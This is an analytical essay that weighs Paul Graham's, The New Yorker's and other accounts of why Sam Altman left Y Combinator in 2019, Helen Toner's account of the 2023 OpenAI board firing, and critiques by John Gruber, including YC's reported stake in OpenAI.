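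A LessWrong commenter found one indirect reason to doubt Graham's account. The Journal's reporter wrote that YC's leaders had "asked him to resign," which would be an odd way to put it after hearing that they had offered Altman a free choice between two jobs. Perhaps Graham explained the choice and the Journal left it out, as newspapers often do, or perhaps he didn't mention it, which would be surprising, since it is by far the strongest point he has made for his version. Either way, the commenter thought that Toner's claim was not obviously false when she made it, given what the Journal had printed, and that seems fair.

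Graham's point about legal power is probably true as well, since the founders had given up control of YC in 2014. But this doesn't settle much, because founders who can't fire a president can still make it very hard for him to stay, especially when one of them chose him for the job.

"Moral pressure" is also a slightly strange phrase for the events Graham described in 2024. People apply pressure to someone who is reluctant. By his account, the founders didn't mind which job Altman took, and Altman agreed at once. Graham may have meant only that moral pressure was the most the founders could ever apply to a YC president. If he meant that they applied it in 2019, the phrase fits The New Yorker's version better than his own.

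### The March dates

In his May 2024 statement, Graham said that OpenAI's announcement of its for-profit subsidiary triggered Altman's departure. Taken literally, this gets the order wrong, because OpenAI announced the subsidiary on 11 March 2019, three days after YC had said that Altman was stepping down.

This is a small problem. A company of that kind takes longer than a weekend to set up, and Altman would have had to tell Livingston about it before telling the public. If Graham meant when he and Livingston learned of the plan, the dates fit his account well. They even support it, because YC announced Altman's departure on a Friday and OpenAI announced his new position the following Monday, which would be quite a coincidence if the two were unrelated.

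But the dates can't show that OpenAI was the only reason. Partners could have been complaining for a year before the subsidiary gave Livingston an occasion to act. A planned subsidiary would also have let Altman leave gracefully, whatever the founders thought of him. In either case, YC would have published its post in the same week.

The chairman episode is harder to reconcile with Graham's explanation, which accounts for why Altman stopped running YC but not for why he lost every other role there within a year or so. A chairman needn't work full-time, so if the founders' only complaint was that Altman was too busy, keeping him as chairman would have been an obvious solution. YC even announced him as chairman, but the title then disappeared, apparently because the partners had never agreed to it.

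There are innocent explanations. Altman may have found that he had no time even to be chairman, or Ralston may have wanted to run YC without his predecessor watching him. Still, by agreeing to leave and then appearing as chairman, Altman looked a lot like someone who was "resisting in practice," as Farrow and Marantz put it.

Livingston, who by Graham's account was the one who spoke to Altman, interviewed him on her podcast, The Social Radars, around December 2024. She introduced him as YC's president from 2014 to 2019 and asked about startups he had recruited, and her co-host asked about his fondest memories of the job. Livingston then moved on to OpenAI without asking why he had left YC. The conversation is very friendly, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that she had forced him out for dishonesty, because people can reconcile in five years and few interviewers would bring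 up having dismissed their guest.

Altman told her in the same interview that he was "extremely not a fighter, anti-confrontation." That would fit with his saying yes immediately in a difficult conversation, and equally with his looking afterwards for a way to avoid doing what he had agreed to.

### Distrust, and when Graham heard of it

Some of the apparent conflict over distrust comes from the word "because," which can refer to the YC partners' reasons or to Livingston's. The partners may have wanted Altman gone because they didn't trust him, while Livingston acted because Altman had taken a second full-time job. Graham could then truthfully deny that he and Livingston had removed Altman over distrust, while a partner could truthfully say that distrust was why so many people at YC were glad to see him go.

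The Journal reported that the partners resented the time Altman spent on OpenAI, and his absence was a large part of the Post's account too. If that was their whole complaint, Graham's offer makes sense, because Altman would no longer have been absent if he had worked on YC full-time. But working full-time would not have resolved complaints that he lied or put himself first. If partners were telling Graham that they couldn't believe what Altman said, it is hard to see why Graham would have been happy for him to stay and do more of the job.

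thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, argued that Graham's reply misstates what The New Yorker had written and fails to contradict it. He is partly right. Farrow and Marantz claimed that Graham had said in private that mistrust was the cause. Graham answered that mistrust was not the cause, which leaves open whether he ever said that it was. But if he is telling the truth about the cause, then readers who took The New Yorker's account as an explanation of Altman's departure have learned something false, and he was entitled to object.

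Graham's account of his remark about lying is compatible with The New Yorker's on timing but differs on wording. The New Yorker places Altman's lying before his departure but does not say when Graham made the remark. Graham says he made it afterwards, and the phrase "had been lying" suggests the same. The New Yorker's version is that Altman had been "lying to us all the time". Graham's is that Altman was "either out of touch or lying", which leaves open that Altman had made an honest mistake. A partner who was already angry with Altman could easily have remembered only the second half of Graham's sentence. Graham may also have spoken more bluntly in 2019 than he now recalls, or there may have been two conversations, since he remembers talking to one partner and The New Yorker refers to colleagues.

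Even the milder version is not very flattering to Altman, because Graham accepts that when he learned the partners had been unhappy, he thought it a real possibility that Altman had lied to him. Graham's point about YC's presidents makes the innocent explanation more likely, since if Ralston made the same mistake, Altman could have made it honestly too. But as Daring Fireball points out, Graham has not vouched for Altman's honesty.

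The accounts do conflict on when Graham learned that partners were unhappy. In The New Yorker's version, partners had complained to him by 2018, which led to his conversation with Altman. In Graham's version, he was still relying on Altman's assurance that everyone was happy until a partner corrected him after the resignation. Graham doesn't explicitly say that this was the first he had heard of it. But if several partners had already complained to him, he could hardly have told this one that Altman had said they were all happy, and he wouldn't have needed to learn that he should ask them.

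The New Yorker puts the complaints before the conversation in which Altman privately agreed to leave, so its account conflicts with Graham's even if Graham dates the resignation from that day.

Graham was there and speaks under his own name, while the people who contradict him are anonymous. But he was recalling one conversation about seven years later, in reply to an article that embarrassed him. Farrow and Marantz spoke to several YC founders and partners, and more than two years earlier the Post's sources had also said that Graham arrived in San Francisco already worried about Altman's conduct. The two reports may share sources, so they may not be fully independent. They still make it more likely than not that Graham had heard at least some complaints before Altman left, and that he misremembers the order of events.

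A dated email could settle the matter. Farrow and Marantz say they relied partly on "contemporaneous materials," but they don't say in the passage what these were or whether any came from Graham.

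## Graham on the 2023 OpenAI board crisis and on trusting Altman

Four years after Altman left YC, OpenAI's board fired him for a reason that sounded like some YC partners' complaints. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, told him on a video call at noon on Friday 17 November 2023. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, reported the board's public reason, that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with it. OpenAI declined to say what he had been less than candid about. Greg Brockman lost his position as chairman and quit the same day. By Monday the company had its third leader in three days, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch who had been in YC's first batch with Altman. More than 500 of the 700-odd employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to Axios'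 *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023). Shear lasted about 72 hours and was "deeply pleased" with how things ended, according to Taylor (2023) in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*. Altman returned with a new board, which included only one of the four directors who had fired him, Adam D'Angelo.

The staff revolt shows that most of OpenAI's employees wanted Altman back, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the board's charge was true. Few employees who signed had seen what Altman told the directors, and many owned equity that would have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed.

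### What Graham and Livingston said at the time

There is little record of how Graham reacted during those five days. O'Brien's report for the Associated Press, published the morning after the dismissal, quoted him calling Altman one of the smartest people he knew and "fundamentally benevolent." But Graham wrote those words in 2014, when he announced Altman's appointment at YC. OpenAI did not yet exist, so they can't be read as a response to its board. O'Brien gave the date, though a hurried reader could have thought Graham was defending Altman that weekend.

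Livingston has been clearer, posting on X that she had backed OpenAI because she believed in Altman. Her early support came up again in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* describes an email in which Brockman asked Marissa Mayer, then the head of Yahoo, for money and listed Livingston among the donors, along with Musk, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel. The email doesn't prove what anyone paid, because Brockman also wrote in it that he was giving $100,000 himself, and he never did.

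Livingston was defending Altman himself rather than the company or its research. That would be a little surprising if she had pushed him out of YC four years earlier for lying to her, so her post slightly supports Graham's account of that episode. But she was explaining a decision she made in 2015, before most of the trouble at YC, and she could stand by it whatever she learned later. She also didn't address whether Altman had been candid with OpenAI's directors.

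Graham's comments to The Wall Street Journal that December were only about Altman's departure from YC, which has no bearing on what Altman told OpenAI's board in 2023.

Graham had a fairly good reason not to address the board's charge. Four months before the crisis, he had told Tyler Cowen that he didn't really know what OpenAI was like on the inside. Without that knowledge, he could say that Altman was talented or that OpenAI would be worse off without him, but not whether Altman had misled its directors.

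### Toner's account of the dismissal

In March 2024 Altman rejoined OpenAI's board after a law firm finished reviewing the affair. Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the review attributed his dismissal to a "loss of trust." This phrase describes how the directors felt about Altman but leaves open whether they were right.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined the OpenAI board in 2021 and resigned after the crisis. On 28 May 2024, the podcast The TED AI Show released her first long interview about it. Her main charge was that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors.

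Hetzner reported two of Toner's examples. The more famous is that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. It is the weaker of the two, though it sounds terrible now. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there expected it to change the company, so Altman may not have thought it worth mentioning.

The other example is more serious. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that treated Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. According to Toner, Altman then began lying to other directors to get her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. If this is true, it was deliberate. The directors could also check it by comparing what he had told each of them.

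Toner lost her fight with Altman, so she had some reason to interpret his actions in the worst light. But she said that all four directors who fired him had concluded they couldn't believe what he told them. Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the firing within days, but he could have regretted it because it nearly destroyed the company, while still believing the charge against Altman.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, had also left that month and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." His complaint supports part of Toner's wider criticism of the company, but it is about priorities and does not show that anyone lied.

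Other insiders had a strong reason to keep quiet. As Hetzner reported, OpenAI's exit agreements had a clause that could strip former employees of equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that he should have. Even if this is true, the silence of former staff was poor evidence that they had no complaints.

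Toner explained why the directors took so long to act. Whenever they raised a concern, she said, Altman could produce "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation." Her point was that after enough of these the directors stopped believing new ones, though she doesn't seem to have thought each one was absurd.

This makes it hard to judge Altman from single incidents, which is how Graham discusses him. Graham said in April 2026 that YC's presidents always tell the founders that the partners are happy, which is a plausible, innocent explanation of one false assurance. Toner's directors could have accepted many explanations as good as that one and still been right to worry when they heard another. But people who have stopped trusting someone will also start to find his honest mistakes suspicious. An outsider would need to see the incidents themselves to know which of these happened at OpenAI.

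Toner also said in the interview that YC had fired Altman. If so, the trouble at OpenAI would look like part of a longer pattern rather than a dispute with one board. Graham replied two days later with his May 2024 statement, in which he denied the firing but did not address her other allegations.

Graham's statement and Toner's interview contradict each other only about YC, though people who argue about Altman tend to treat them as rival verdicts on him. If Graham is completely right about YC, Toner loses one piece of supporting evidence, which was second-hand because she had never worked there. What she said about OpenAI is unaffected, because she was on its board and Graham was not. Likewise, even if Altman lied to OpenAI's directors in 2023, it doesn't follow that Livingston and Graham removed him from YC for lying in 2019.

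### Correcting the record without vouching for him

In April 2026, Graham posted several times about The New Yorker's account of Altman's departure from YC, denying that YC had removed him. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, complained that Graham was "dancing around the core question" in the article's headline, whether Altman can be trusted. Denying that YC removed Altman is not the same as calling him honest. Gruber thinks a clear, unqualified statement from Graham that Altman is honest would carry tremendous weight, so he finds it conspicuous that Graham hasn't made one.

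Graham said he was posting because false accounts of his own actions annoyed him, not to defend Altman. Someone correcting a false report about himself has little reason to vouch for the other person involved, so we can't infer much about Altman from the lack of praise in Graham's posts.

Still, most people would vouch for someone they liked and thought honest, particularly if many others were calling him dishonest. Graham has also praised Altman freely. So I think Gruber is right that the omission means something, but it could mean several things. Graham may have doubts about Altman's honesty. He may think Altman is honest but expect that saying so would start another week of arguments. Or he may believe that a correction is more convincing from someone who isn't taking sides, in which case "It's not because I want to defend Sam" was a sensible thing to write.

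Gruber also overlooks a defence of Altman from only a month earlier. On The Social Radars in March 2026, Graham and Livingston rejected the suspicion that Altman had made OpenAI a nonprofit as a trick. But their reason was that the nonprofit form had served him badly. They could have said the same about someone they thought was a habitual liar, so their defence doesn't undermine Gruber's main point.

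Aaron Swartz, another member of YC's first batch, was much less reluctant to judge. Not long before his death in 2013, Swartz, a gifted programmer, warned friends that Altman "can never be trusted," according to the New Yorker passage that Daring Fireball quotes. Gruber knew Swartz fairly well and gives the warning a lot of weight because he can't think of anyone who ever accused Swartz of lying.

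That is a good reason to believe Swartz meant it, but not much reason to believe he was right, since honest people often misjudge others. The friends who passed on the warning were also recalling a conversation from more than a decade earlier. The remark is still worth knowing because Swartz formed his opinion before OpenAI existed, so he had no stake in the later fight over it. He and Graham got to know Altman in the same small group in 2005 and came away with very different impressions, or at least impressions of different things. Graham wrote about whether Altman would get what he wanted, while Swartz was talking about whether Altman could be believed.

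Gruber says that The New Yorker found no smoking gun, but he still considers it "unambiguous" that Altman is not a man of great integrity. Graham's silence is not enough to support that conclusion, which has to rest on the testimony of people like Toner who dealt with Altman directly.

### Y Combinator's share of OpenAI

In May 2026 Gruber added a second criticism, that Graham has money at stake. YC owns part of OpenAI, and Gruber had trouble finding out how much. Eventually an unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors told him it was about 0.6%. At OpenAI's valuation at the time, $852 billion, that stake was worth about $5.1 billion.

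Gruber then writes that Graham "personally has billions of dollars at stake." That doesn't follow from the $5.1 billion figure, which is the value of YC's holding, because Graham is one of several people with a claim on YC's profits. He and Livingston are two of its four founders, later partners may have shares, and if the stake belongs to one of YC's investment funds, most of the gain would normally go to outside investors. For the couple to have even $2 billion at stake between them, they would need a claim on almost two fifths of YC's holding. They may have that much, but Gruber offers no evidence of it.

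Graham gave up control of YC in 2014, but he could have kept a share of its profits, so his giving up control doesn't establish the size of his financial interest in OpenAI either. Livingston's early gift to OpenAI doesn't help establish hers, because a donation to a nonprofit doesn't buy shares. The 0.6% figure is second-hand and comes from one anonymous source. It is reasonable to assume that Graham and Livingston have a large financial interest in OpenAI, but not to give a figure for it.

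Altman has the same kind of indirect interest. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, whom Gruber quotes, pointed out in December 2023 that Altman's claim to have no equity in OpenAI was "only half the truth," because he owned part of YC and YC owned part of OpenAI. Marcus guessed that this interest might be worth tens of millions of dollars. Altman had run both organisations, so he presumably knew about it, though he may have thought it too small or too indirect to mention. His answer was literally true but gave people a false impression, which is rather close to what OpenAI's board meant when it said he was not consistently candid.

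If Graham were mainly trying to protect the value of YC's shares, the obvious move would be to announce that Altman is honest. That would be easy to do, and Gruber himself thinks it would be powerful. Graham hasn't done it, and he has even confirmed in public that he once thought Altman might have been lying to him. Gruber's two criticisms are therefore in tension, because the more conspicuous Graham's refusal to vouch for Altman is, the less his financial interest seems to determine what he says.

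Graham's financial interest matters more for what he leaves out than for what he says. An investor who wouldn't lie for money might still choose not to volunteer an embarrassing story, and readers can't know whether Graham has one. His interest is therefore only a small reason to doubt his denials that YC fired Altman, but it makes his silence about Altman's conduct weak evidence that there was nothing to tell.

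For the same reason, Graham's shares make the private remarks that The New Yorker attributes to him a bit more credible, since people seldom invent damaging stories about the head of a company they partly own. But the shares don't help settle the open question of whether he made the remarks in the form his colleagues remember.

Gruber is right that journalists who quote Graham on Altman should mention YC's stake. It takes one sentence, and readers can decide for themselves whether it matters. But Graham would have a reason to be protective of Altman even if YC had no stake. He chose Altman to run YC without considering anyone else, and told the public that Altman was benevolent. If Altman turns out to be dishonest, Graham, who is famous for judging founders, was badly wrong about the one he praised most.
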